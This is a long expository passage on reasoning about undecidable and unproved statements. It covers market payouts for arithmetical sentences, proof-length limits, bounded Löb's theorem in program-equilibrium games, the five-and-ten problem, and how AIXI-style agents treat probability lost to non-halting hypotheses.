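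A better rule tracks the top row that is still black across the corner. The holder has $1 if this is the same row as the day before, and $0 if the row has changed or no such row exists. If the sentence is true, the grid has an all-black row and the payout eventually stays at $1. If the sentence is false, the payout keeps returning to $0, but the rule can still fail because the payout may be $1 on nearly all the days in between.

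### Why no payout rule works

A payout rule is a program that calculates an amount for every day and every sentence. The amounts should approach $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it is false. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no such rule covers all sentences at the fourth level of the arithmetical hierarchy (Σ4 or Π4). In their proof, "the payout approaches $1" is a third-level statement because it has three alternating quantifiers: *for every* margin *there is* a day such that *for every* later day the payout is within that margin of $1. A rule that covered all fourth-level sentences would therefore turn each one into a third-level sentence with the same truth value, and no program can do that. The same argument rules out scoring rules, which reward forecasters according to the credence they gave to the truth.

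The obstacle already appears at the second level, where the grid sentences are. Suppose a payout rule existed for them. Write a program q that, on input n, calculates the payouts for the sentence "q halts on every input", starting from day n, and halts when it finds one below 50 cents. (Programs can refer to their own code.)

- If q halts on every input, there are payouts below 50 cents on arbitrarily late days. The payouts don't approach $1, although the sentence is true.
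- If q runs forever on some input n, no payout from day n onwards is below 50 cents. The payouts don't approach $0, although the sentence is false.

### A game between holder and issuer

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let the payout depend on choices that the holder and the issuer make. They adapt a game by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, in which one player defends a sentence and the other attacks it:

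1. If the sentence begins with "there is an x", the holder chooses a finite set of numbers. The sentence becomes the claim that at least one of them works.
2. If it begins with "for every x", the issuer chooses a finite set of numbers. The sentence becomes the claim that all of them work.
3. The players continue until only a calculation is left. The issuer pays the holder $1 if the result is "true" and nothing if it is "false".

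"There are infinitely many primes" means that for every n there is a prime larger than n. The issuer moves first and chooses, say, 10 and 1,000. The ticket is then on "there is a prime larger than 10, and there is a prime larger than 1,000". The holder tests 1,001, 1,002 and so on, finds that 1,009 is prime, and gives it as the answer to both challenges. A calculation confirms that 1,009 is prime and larger than both numbers, and the holder collects $1. The same search wins whatever numbers the issuer chooses, and the holder can use it without knowing Euclid's proof that it always ends.

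In the grid example, the holder of "there is an all-black row" moves first. If the holder chooses row 4, the issuer answers with column 5, where that row is white. The corner rule failed because it added a new row whenever it added a column, but here the holder has to choose rows before the issuer chooses columns.

In Hintikka's original game, players choose single numbers. Letting them choose finite sets helps a holder who knows that row 3 or row 8 is all black but doesn't know which. The holder can choose both, and the issuer then has to find a white square in each.

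### What the prices approach

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine a market in which programs trade these tickets and play the games. Each program starts with a limited amount of money, so those that trade or play badly go bankrupt. A program may pass for as many days as it needs to calculate a move. The price of a sentence balances demand for tickets on it against demand for tickets on its negation, and the buyers on the two sides play each other. The market as a whole wins as many games as it loses, so no program can make unlimited money from it. Every price converges, for the same reason as in logical induction.

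They call a sentence constructively true if some computable strategy for the holder beats every computable strategy for the issuer. Their main theorem is that the price of a ticket on such a sentence approaches $1. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could keep buying tickets, play the winning strategy and gain at least 10 cents on each. Likewise, the price approaches $0 if the issuer has a computable winning strategy.

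These two results can't both hold without a further condition. The sentence "every program on this list halts" shows why. If it is true, the holder wins by running the programs the issuer chooses until they halt. If it is false, the issuer wins by choosing one that never halts, which takes no calculation because the issuer can always give the same fixed number. One side always has a computable winning strategy, so the prices would approach 1 for every true sentence of this kind and 0 for every false one. But a program calculates the prices, so they would be a payout rule of the kind that q rules out.

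The proof has a gap because a losing player can pass forever. If the issuer chooses an endless program, the holder can keep running it without ever answering, so the issuer never collects. A trader with a winning strategy can run out of money while waiting. The issuer of a ticket on "the ZF machine never halts" can also stall by never choosing a number of steps.

A deadline would force the players to move, but it would also change the sentence. If the holder has a computable time limit for showing that each program halts, the ticket becomes a bet on "every program on this list halts within its limit", which is falsifiable and can be false even when the original sentence is true.

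### True sentences with no computable strategy

Even if every player eventually moves, some true sentences are not constructively true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains that a sentence is true exactly when its defender has a winning strategy in Hintikka's game, but that strategy need not be computable. One example is "For every program p there is a number t such that p halts within t steps or never halts." This is true because if p halts, t can be its running time, and if it doesn't, any t will do.

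To win the game, the holder has to produce a suitable t for whichever program p the issuer chooses. A program that always did so would solve the halting problem, because we could run p for t steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it never halts. The issuer has no winning strategy either, since the sentence is true. The sentence's price converges, but the theorem gives no information about the limit. In logical induction the price approaches 1, because PA proves the sentence.

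Boyer and Sandu (2012), in *Between proof and truth*, show that proofs in PA don't in general provide computable winning strategies, and that no sound and effective proof system can prove all the sentences that have one. The connection with proofs is closer if players may take back moves. In the example, the holder can start with t = 0. If the issuer replies with a number of steps s by which p has halted, the holder changes t to s and wins. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest using such games to measure the strength of a theory by how much money a program could make if it traded and played only according to the theory.

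### From "it is true" to "we will construct a witness"

The price of "there is an all-black row" is therefore something like the probability that traders will find a set of rows in which their opponents can't find the white squares they need. That is not quite a credence that such a row exists. This is a constructivist reading, on which evidence for the sentence counts only if it helps someone win the game.

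The change is small for the ZF machine. Someone who bets that it never halts has nothing to construct, while an opponent has to produce a contradiction in ZF. But the obviously true sentence about p and t could have a price well below 1, and that price would be no reason to doubt the sentence.

One defence of the constructive reading is that a buyer doesn't have to find the winning strategy alone. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh put every possible player into their theoretical market, so any computable strategy eventually takes part. A trader can also buy a ticket before anyone knows how to win with it, and wait for a suitable player to appear.

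In a real market, finding and running a strategy costs money, so a true sentence could have a low price because defending it takes far more computing time than attacking it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest selling strategies in a separate market, so that traders could see this cost and adjust the sentence's price for it. They leave open how to interpret the limiting prices of sentences for which neither side has a computable winning strategy. These prices can't form an ordinary probability distribution, because they would then have to satisfy the Gaifman condition, which no limit of computable prices can satisfy.

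## Stopping the search: limits on proof length and running time

Someone who has to bet today can't calculate for as many days as they need, unlike the traders in a theoretical market. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. Coherence requires certainty about every digit of π, so a coherent bettor would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, quote Savage's suspicion, which he could not prove, that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem arises for every logical consequence of what the bettor knows, not just for digits of π.

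A simple policy is to search for an answer up to a fixed limit and then act on whatever the search has found.

### What a limited search can settle

A program can decide whether ZF proves a given statement in at most N symbols, because there are only finitely many strings that short and it can check each one. Without the limit on length, no program can decide for every statement whether ZF proves it.

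Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give code for such a search. It tries every string made from the 100 printable characters of the programming language Python, so a limit of N means checking about 100^N strings. At a billion strings per second, this takes:

| N | Strings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 10^16 | 4 months |
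| 10 | 10^20 | 3,200 years |
| 20 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^23 years |

Hardly any useful proofs fit into 20 characters, so real theorem-proving programs skip almost all strings and try promising ones first. If the right proof is first on the list, the search ends in a fraction of a second, as Critch and colleagues point out. But a selective search that fails may have missed a proof, whereas a complete search that fails shows that no proof of N symbols or fewer exists.

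Even a complete search that fails doesn't show that the statement is false or has no proof. We can't avoid this by choosing a large enough N for each statement. If a program could calculate, from any statement, a limit that its shortest proof would never exceed, we could decide whether the statement has a proof by searching up to that limit. No program can decide this for every statement in a theory like PA or ZF. So for any limit we could calculate from a theorem's length, there are theorems whose shortest proofs exceed it.

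A limit on running time works similarly. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a busy beaver decider that checked five-state machines for a repeated configuration and stopped looking after 1,000 steps. The two kinds of limit can give very different results for the same machine. No simulation will ever reach the end of the six-state champion's run, but people have proved that it halts. If a machine halts after 107 steps, running it is much easier than searching through strings for a proof that it halts.

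### Short truths with enormous proofs

In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed how to find true statements that are easy to write down but have only enormous proofs in a given theory. One example is the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

The sentence "This sentence has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if PA is consistent, because such a proof would let PA refute the sentence too, as with Gödel's sentence G. PA can prove the sentence by checking every string below that length, but this proof has at least a googolplex symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

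The argument in the last paragraph is short because it assumes that PA is consistent. If we add that assumption to PA as an axiom, we can turn the argument into a formal proof of manageable length. This is an example of Gödel's speed-up theorem, by which a stronger theory can have much shorter proofs of statements that the weaker theory already proves. A reasoner whose search has failed may therefore do better to look for a new axiom it has reason to trust than to raise N.

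### Ruling out short contradictions

If ZF is consistent, it can't prove that the machine searching it for a contradiction never halts. But for every n, ZF can prove that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer, by checking all the strings up to that length. That proof would grow exponentially with n, so the practical question is whether ZF can prove the same statement in a reasonable number of symbols.

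*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what logicians know about the lengths of shortest proofs. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a theory's shortest proof that it has no contradiction provable in n symbols or fewer must itself have at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive number that depends on the theory. The argument uses a sentence like Gödel's, "this sentence has no proof of n symbols or fewer", which can only be proved in more than n symbols. This sentence follows easily from the theory's consistency up to a somewhat greater length, so a very short proof of that consistency would give a proof of the sentence in n symbols or fewer, which is impossible.

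Pudlák proved that there are much shorter proofs than the exhaustive check. For many theories, including PA and ZF, their length is at most a fixed power of n. A proof with n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. The theory can define truth for those formulas, though it can't define truth for all formulas at once. It can then prove that every line of such a proof is true, so the last line can't be 0 = 1.

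Such a proof can cover far more of the ZF machine's run than we could simulate. To rule out contradictions of up to 50 symbols, the machine would have to test about 10^100 strings. But Pudlák also points out that a consistency proof is useless if it comes from a theory we don't already believe to be consistent. If ZF is inconsistent, it proves all of these statements, including the false ones.

Proofs in other theories would be more persuasive to someone who doubts ZF, but they may be much longer. Adding the axiom "T is consistent" to a theory T gives a stronger theory. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that the length of T's shortest proof that this stronger theory has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols grows faster than any power of n. Proving the conjecture would be very hard, since it implies that P ≠ NP. Proofs in a stronger theory about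 a weaker one can be short. For example, ZF proves that PA is consistent, and substituting a particular n into that theorem gives a proof whose length grows no faster than the number of digits in n.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who doesn't accept "PA is consistent" as meaningful but does understand "the shortest contradiction in PA has more than n symbols". This sceptic accepts a weaker system, and if conjectures like Pudlák's are right, any proof in that system will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. The sceptic could read the whole proof and still think it worthwhile to look for a contradiction of the proof's length. A logical inductor, by contrast, comes to give such bounds on the length of a contradiction credences near 1 without waiting for the proofs.

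### Inconsistent theories that are safe for short proofs

In 1971 Rohit Parikh studied an inconsistent theory in which every proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to complete. The theory adds the word "feasible" to arithmetic. Its axioms for the word are that 0 is feasible, that adding 1 to a feasible number gives a feasible number, that sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, and that a particular enormous number is not feasible. In principle, we could derive a contradiction by starting at 0 and adding 1 until we reached that number.

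The number has to be too large for a short proof to reach by shortcuts. For example, 10^128 is too small, because we can reach it in a few lines by squaring 10 seven times. According to Carbone (2000), in *Cycling in proofs and feasibility*, Parikh showed that with a suitable number, sufficiently short proofs in the theory prove only true statements of arithmetic.

In *Length of proofs and consistency of formal systems by Prikh*, Sazonov (1998) calls a system feasibly consistent if no proof short enough to write in a book leads to a contradiction. Silver (1998) replies in *unsurveyability*, quoting Sazonov's estimate that the shortest contradictions in some of these systems have more than about 2^1000 symbols, and asks whether any of the systems are natural.

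For a reasoner who reads only short proofs, Parikh's inconsistent theory is safer than the consistent theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which has a false axiom. But Parikh's result doesn't make every inconsistent theory safe. If the shortest contradiction in ZF had 10^50 symbols, mathematicians would never find it, but some of the short theorems they prove might still be false.

### Programs that act when the search ends

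A program that has to act needs a default for when its search finds nothing. Critch and colleagues study such programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma when they can read each other's code. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

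One of these programs, CUPOD, searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against an opponent that always defects, CUPOD with k = 10 cooperates, because even this obvious fact has no ten-character proof. With k = 10^9 it finds a proof and defects.

FairBot, which Critch and colleagues call DUPOC, has the opposite default. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects if it finds none. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

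When k is large, two copies of FairBot that play each other both find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. About 95% of an audience of some 100 computer science students and faculty predicted that both would defect. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both searches must fail. For the same reason that the copies of FairBot cooperate, two copies of CUPOD both find a proof of defection and defect, although their default is to cooperate.

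### The bounded form of Löb's theorem

The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem is that if PA proves "if PA proves p, then p is true", then PA proves p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends it to proofs of limited length.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBot with limit k cooperate", and let f be a computable function. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem concludes that there is a threshold beyond which the system proves p(k) for every k. It requires four things of the system and the limit:

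- The system can describe every computable function.
- It can write a number k with about log k characters, as ordinary decimal notation does.
- It allows abbreviations in proofs.
- If a statement has a proof of m characters, the system can prove that fact in at most E(m) characters, for some computable function E. The limit f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k), multiplied by any constant, for every constant c.

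The proof starts with a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself: "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true". The function g grows faster than log k, but slowly enough to leave room below f(k) for the steps that follow.

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can also prove that this proof exists. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k).
2. For large k, the combined proof has at most f(k) characters. By the original assumption, p(k) is then true.
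3. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. But that is exactly what ψ(k) asserts, so we have proved ψ(k).
4. This argument works for all large k at once. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k the resulting proof of ψ(k) fits within g(k). By step 3, p(k) is true.

For FairBot, f(k) = k. If "both copies cooperate" has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so the theorem's assumption holds. The proof avoids an infinite regress by referring to itself instead of following each copy's reasoning about the other.

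Critch and colleagues assume that E(m) is at most a constant times m. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this with a polynomial bound, which is enough for FairBot because every power of log k eventually falls below k.

The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold. In September 2026 *Math for AI safety* listed calculating it for a specific proof system as an open problem. The lengths are compared inside the proof, so the system itself must be able to prove that the limit is large enough. This also remains to be checked for a specific system.

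### The five-and-ten problem

The same kind of proof can make a program choose badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It is given its own code and the rule that it receives whatever it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y". If it finds a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

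Taking the $10 is obviously better, but consider this statement:

"If I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0."

Suppose the program finds a proof of this. It then takes the $5 and receives $5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement has a proof, and the bounded version of the theorem implies that this proof is within the search limit if the limit is high enough. In that case, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

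With a very low limit, the program would have found no proof and taken the $10. Searching longer leaves it worse off, although everything it proves is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof it finds a spurious proof.

Changing the search order can help. A program that looks for any proof comparing the two actions, trying short proofs first, takes the $10 here because the correct comparison is very easy to prove. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows why this isn't reliable. Suppose the program receives the $10 only after a long, complicated calculation. A genuine proof that the $10 is better then has to follow the calculation, so it may be longer than a spurious proof, which can skip the calculation because in that proof the program never takes the $10.

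Another safeguard is to make the program take an action immediately if it proves that it won't take that action. If its proof system is sound, the program can never find such a proof within its limit. PA can still prove which action the program takes by tracing its execution, but that proof must be longer than the limit, as *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* explains for a program of this kind. The same post gives an example in which PA proves that one statement implies another, although intuitively the second wouldn't follow if the first were true. So preventing the program from predicting its own action doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about the alternatives.

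A little uncertainty doesn't prevent this mistake either. A program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Demski and Garrabrant also consider having the program occasionally try each action at random, without being able to predict when. It would soon learn that the $10 is worth more. In other cases the lesson would be misleading, because the results of a rare, unpredictable action can differ from those of a policy. For example, a security guard might go unpunished for one random theft, but nobody would hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

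### Does a limit give a statement a meaning?

We could use a limit to give every statement one of three labels: "proved at N", "refuted at N" or "undecided at N". A program can calculate these labels, unlike the value ⊥ or coherent credences. Suppose the search uses the axioms of ZF, and ZF is consistent and proves no false statement about halting. As N rises, the labels change as follows:

| Statement | Label at small N | Label as N rises |
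|---|---|---|
| "This machine halts after 107 steps" (true) | Undecided | Proved |
| "`while true: continue` never halts" | Undecided | Proved |
| A true sentence whose shortest ZF proof has a googolplex symbols | Undecided | Undecided until N reaches a googolplex, then proved |
| "The ZF machine never halts" | Undecided | Undecided forever |
| "Antihydra never halts" | Undecided | Unknown |

A statement that has a proof within the limit still has one when the limit is raised. But "undecided at N" covers statements that a slightly larger N would decide, statements that would take longer than the age of the universe to decide, and statements that ZF neither proves nor refutes. No algorithm can compute how far to raise N before the statements that remain undecided are all independent, since that would again let us decide what ZF proves.

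The label also depends on how we write proofs. A new abbreviation can shorten a theorem's proof enough to fit within the limit without changing the theorem.

The statements proved at N aren't closed under ordinary logic either. Suppose "A" and "A implies B" each have proofs of 900 symbols. Joining them gives a proof of B with a little over 1,800 symbols, and there may be no shorter one. In that case, at N = 1,000, A and "A implies B" are proved but B is undecided. Giving proved statements credence 1, undecided ones 1/2 and refuted ones 0 would then be incoherent, because A and "A implies B" would get credence 1 but B only 1/2.

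The labels usefully record what a particular search has found, but they fail as an account of what an endless computation means, because they describe the search as much as the computation.

### How long to search

In Savage's example, suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, so it is worth $1 on average, and calculating the digit is worth up to $9 more. The bettor should calculate it if that costs less than $9.

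A proof search is harder to value because it may fail. Let V be the amount the reasoner would gain by learning the answer before acting, q(N) the probability that a search up to limit N succeeds, and c(N) the amount the reasoner gives up to run that search. The reasoner should choose the N that maximizes q(N) × V − c(N). It should keep raising the limit only while the increase in q(N), multiplied by V, is greater than the increase in c(N).

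The cost of brute-force search rises so quickly with length that the stakes make little difference to how far it is worth searching. Suppose computer time costs $1 an hour and the computer checks a billion strings per second. A search up to 8 characters costs about $2,800, and one up to 10 costs about $28 million. Each extra character multiplies the cost by 100, so stakes a million times higher would justify only about three more characters, unless the chance of success also rose. Trying proofs in a better order helps far more than a larger budget.

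The probability q(N) varies greatly between our examples. If ZF is consistent and proves no false statement about halting, searching it for a proof about whether the machine that looks for contradictions in ZF halts has no chance of success, so the best limit is 0. A search about Antihydra has some chance, which we can estimate roughly from the rate at which researchers settle similar six-state machines. But no general method calculates q(N), and estimating it also takes time. The reasoner could ask how long to spend on the estimate, and then how long to spend deciding that. At some point it has to use a rule of thumb that it hasn't checked, so Savage's worry partly remains.

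MacFie (2017) builds a model of fair bets on unproved statements and discusses the trade-off between the quality of the credences and the resources needed to compute them. Seidenfeld and colleagues complain that proposals which relax the demand for logical certainty usually come without a theory of how to make decisions. They suggest measuring how incoherent a bettor is instead of forbidding incoherence. On one of their measures, someone who gives a credence of 1/10 to the correct digit of π is incoherent by 0.9. We can use this measure to compare errors after the fact, but the bettor can't calculate the figure without knowing the digit.

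The choice of default matters as much as the choice of N. In the five-and-ten problem, the default happened to be the right action. With k = 10, CUPOD cooperated by default and let an opponent that always defects take all the points. For the ZF machine, every limit leads to the default, so the choice of limit affects only how long the search runs.

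## Choosing when a hypothesis stops computing

A reasoner can decide when to stop its own search, but it may also rely on programs that stop producing output without warning. Suppose it makes predictions by running many programs that model the world, and some of them get stuck in a loop. It then has to choose an action while assigning some probability to hypotheses that make no prediction.

This problem comes up in Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. The task is to predict the next symbol, 0 or 1, of a sequence that arrives one symbol at a time. Each hypothesis is a program that prints its own sequence and may toss coins to do so. The predictor starts by giving shorter programs more weight. After each symbol, it shifts weight towards the programs that gave that symbol a high probability.

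### Why the silent programs have to stay

Using only programs that never stop printing would be simpler, but no algorithm can pick them out. For example, suppose a program prints 0, 1, 0, then simulates Antihydra and prints more symbols only if Antihydra halts. Nobody has proved whether this program ever prints a fourth symbol. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a predictor that aims to cover every computable hypothesis therefore has to include some that stop printing.

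Switching to another computable predictor doesn't help, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating its prediction at each step and adding whichever symbol it gives the lower probability. A program can print this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

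Allowing programs to stop producing output avoids a similar contradiction. Suppose we had a computable list of all the computable functions that always give an answer. Define a new function that takes a number n, finds the nth function's answer for n, and adds 1. This function is computable and always gives an answer, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every function there. If the list also includes functions that sometimes run forever, the new function can be on it, because it can run forever when given its own position in the list. In the same way, if we allow programs that stop producing output, we can list all the hypotheses and combine them into a weighted mixture that belongs to the same class. Leonid Levin made this construction rigorous around 1970.

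### Semimeasure loss

Write ν(x) for the probability that a program's output starts with the string x. If the program always continues, ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). If it may fall silent after x, we know only that ν(x) is at least as large as the sum. A function that meets this weaker condition is a semimeasure, and the shortfall is its semimeasure loss at x:

L(x) = ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1).

For example, suppose a program tosses two coins before each symbol. It prints 0 if the first coin is heads, prints 1 if the coins are tails and then heads, and loops forever if both are tails.

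| x | ν(x) | ν(x0) | ν(x1) | L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

After any string, a quarter of the remaining probability goes missing, which domain theory would put on ⊥.

In Solomonoff's mixture, the probabilities of a string's two continuations always add up to less than the probability of the string itself. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that the missing part can be almost all of the string's probability. For a chosen number n, a procedure starts with the empty string and searches for a next symbol that would give the extended string a probability above 2^(−n). Whenever it finds one, it adds the other symbol instead. Each addition lowers the string's probability by more than 2^(−n), so this can happen only finitely often. After the last addition,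 neither continuation has a probability above 2^(−n).

The finished string is far more probable than that, because a short program prints it. Given only the number n, the program carries out the same search, prints each symbol as it goes, and then searches forever without printing anything more. About 2 log₂ n bits are enough to specify n, so the string's probability is at least a constant times 1/n². The share of this probability that goes to any next symbol is therefore at most a constant times n²/2^n, which approaches 0 as n grows.

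Someone who only wants to know which symbol is more likely can compare the probabilities of 0 and 1 and ignore the chance that neither appears. An agent can't ignore that chance if its actions affect it.

### A choice that depends on the missing probability

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that applies Solomonoff's idea to decisions. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It chooses actions to maximise expected total reward under a mixture of programs that model the environment.

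Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with a "perilous" environment that offers two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment never produces anything again. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t, so always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Let v be the value of always taking action 2, and let c be the value we assign to silence from the first step onwards. With probability 1/2, the agent receives a reward of 2, which counts for 1. It then faces the same situation with all the weights halved, which is worth v/2. So

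v = ½(1 + v/2) + ½c, which gives v = ⅔(1 + c).

Action 2 is better if c is above 1/2 and worse if c is below 1/2. The first three treatments of the missing probability give:

| Treatment | Reasoning | Value of always taking action 2 | Better action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Silence brings no more reward, so c = 0 | 2/3 | 1 | Given by Wyeth and Hutter |
| Ignorance, worst case, with rewards of at least 1 | The lowest reward at every step is worth 1, so c = 1 | 4/3 | 2 | Calculation |
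| Renormalising | The silent outcome drops out, so v = 1 + v/2 | 2 | 2 | Calculation |

Wyeth and Hutter note that the worst-case value is higher than 2/3 but don't calculate it.

### Silence as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying. The agent chooses each action after receiving an observation, so if no observation arrives, it never acts again. They prove that the agent values every policy as if the end of observations led to a state with a reward of 0 forever. That 0 comes from adding up only the rewards that arrive, so nobody has to specify it.

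This makes the agent's choices depend on where we put the zero of the reward scale, although adding the same number to every reward normally changes no decision. Suppose we subtract 3 from the rewards in the perilous environment, which lowers them to −2 and −1. Always taking action 1 is now worth −2, and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3. An action that caused certain death at once would be worth 0, more than either. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative and another action has positive value, but seeks it if all rewards are negative.

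An agent that has to learn about its environment also becomes overconfident. Suppose it gives equal weight to the perilous environment and to a safe one in which action 2 always pays 2. Each time it takes action 2 and survives, the odds of the perilous environment halve, so after ten survivals they are 1:1,024. Only an end to its observations could be evidence for the perilous environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches 0 along the path it actually takes, even if the danger is real. An agent that always takes action 1, however, gets no evidence about action 2 and may go on believing it is deadly.

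The main objection to reading semimeasure loss as a chance of death is that a program can stop producing output for unrelated reasons. The program that gets stuck simulating Antihydra does so for reasons unrelated to anyone's survival. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a chance of death. Sterkenburg makes a related point about reading it as the end of the universe. Solomonoff's framework is supposed to code every prediction problem as a sequence of 0s and 1s, so a hypothesis that predicts an end could print a code for it.

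### Rescaling the probabilities that remain

Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1. After the string x, the probability of 0 becomes ν(x0)/(ν(x0) + ν(x1)). For the program with two coins, the probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 become 2/3 and 1/3. The rescaled mixture gives every string at least as much probability as the original did, so it predicts just as well, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

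Lattimore and colleagues found a case where rescaling improves predictions. In their sequence, every second symbol repeats the one before it, while the others follow no pattern that a program could produce. The rescaled predictor's probability for the correct repeated symbol approaches 1, but the original predictor's can fail to. Lattimore and colleagues showed this by joining strings after which almost all the probability is missing, then doubling every symbol.

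The original predictor's mistake is that it keeps assigning a substantial probability to the sequence stopping, although the sequence never stops. The mistake can't be that it favours the wrong symbol, because the rescaled predictor succeeds on this sequence.

Another way to rescale is to first remove every program that will eventually stop printing, even while it is still printing. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines the result as the "measure mixture". Suppose there are only two programs, with equal weight. One prints 0 and then stops, and the other prints 1 forever. Solomonoff's method gives a probability of 1/2 that the first symbol is 0, because both programs print a first symbol. The measure mixture, once rescaled to add up to 1, gives a probability of 1 that the first symbol is 1.

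In the perilous environment, rescaling treats the half of the probability where the hypothesis produces no output as if it would have turned out like the other half. This is reasonable if the missing output is only a fault in our model. If the environment really can end, the value of 2 is an average over only the cases where it continues, and an agent that always takes action 2 has just a 1 in 1,024 chance of collecting ten rewards.

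### Silence as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A hypothesis that stops producing output is then compatible with every way of dividing that probability among the possible next symbols. For the program with two coins, the probability that the first symbol is 0 could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. The set of all the resulting probability distributions is called a credal set.

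A decision needs a way to get a value from this set. Wyeth and Hutter use an integral that Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a payoff f that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, taken over all b from 0 upwards.

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability guaranteed to go to outcomes that pay at least b. Suppose a ticket pays $3 if the first symbol of the two-coin program is 0 and $1 if it is 1. The ticket is certain to pay at least $1, so values of b up to 1 contribute 1. For b between 1 and 3, the guaranteed probability is 1/2, which contributes another 2 × 1/2 = 1, for a total of $2.

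We get the same result by assigning the missing ¼ of probability to the symbol with the lower payoff: ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. For bounded payoffs, the Choquet integral here always equals the lowest expected payoff in the credal set. If the ticket paid nothing for silence, it would be worth $1.75. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 would instead make it worth about $2.33.

In the perilous environment, the worst case fills the gap with the lowest possible reward at every later step. The value of 4/3 therefore depends on 1 being the lowest reward on the list. If we add 0 to the list, the value of always taking action 2 drops to 2/3 and action 1 becomes the better choice, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value equals AIXI's usual value whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. In that setting, the same actions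 are best under the death and worst-case readings.

Unlike the death reading, the worst-case reading doesn't depend on where zero is on the reward scale. If we subtract 3 from both possible rewards, always taking action 1 is worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 − 3 = −5/3, so action 2 is still better.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. When the possible rewards are 1 and 2, pessimism doesn't affect the choice. Filling the gaps as favourably as possible gives action 2 a value of 2, so its value under every distribution in the credal set is between 4/3 and 2, which is higher than the value of action 1. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the range is 2/3 to 2, and the credal set alone doesn't determine which action is better. The choice then depends on the worst-case rule, which needs its own justification. Wyeth and Hutter suggest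 that a philosophically justified way to rescale the probabilities might be better.

### An oracle that fills the gaps

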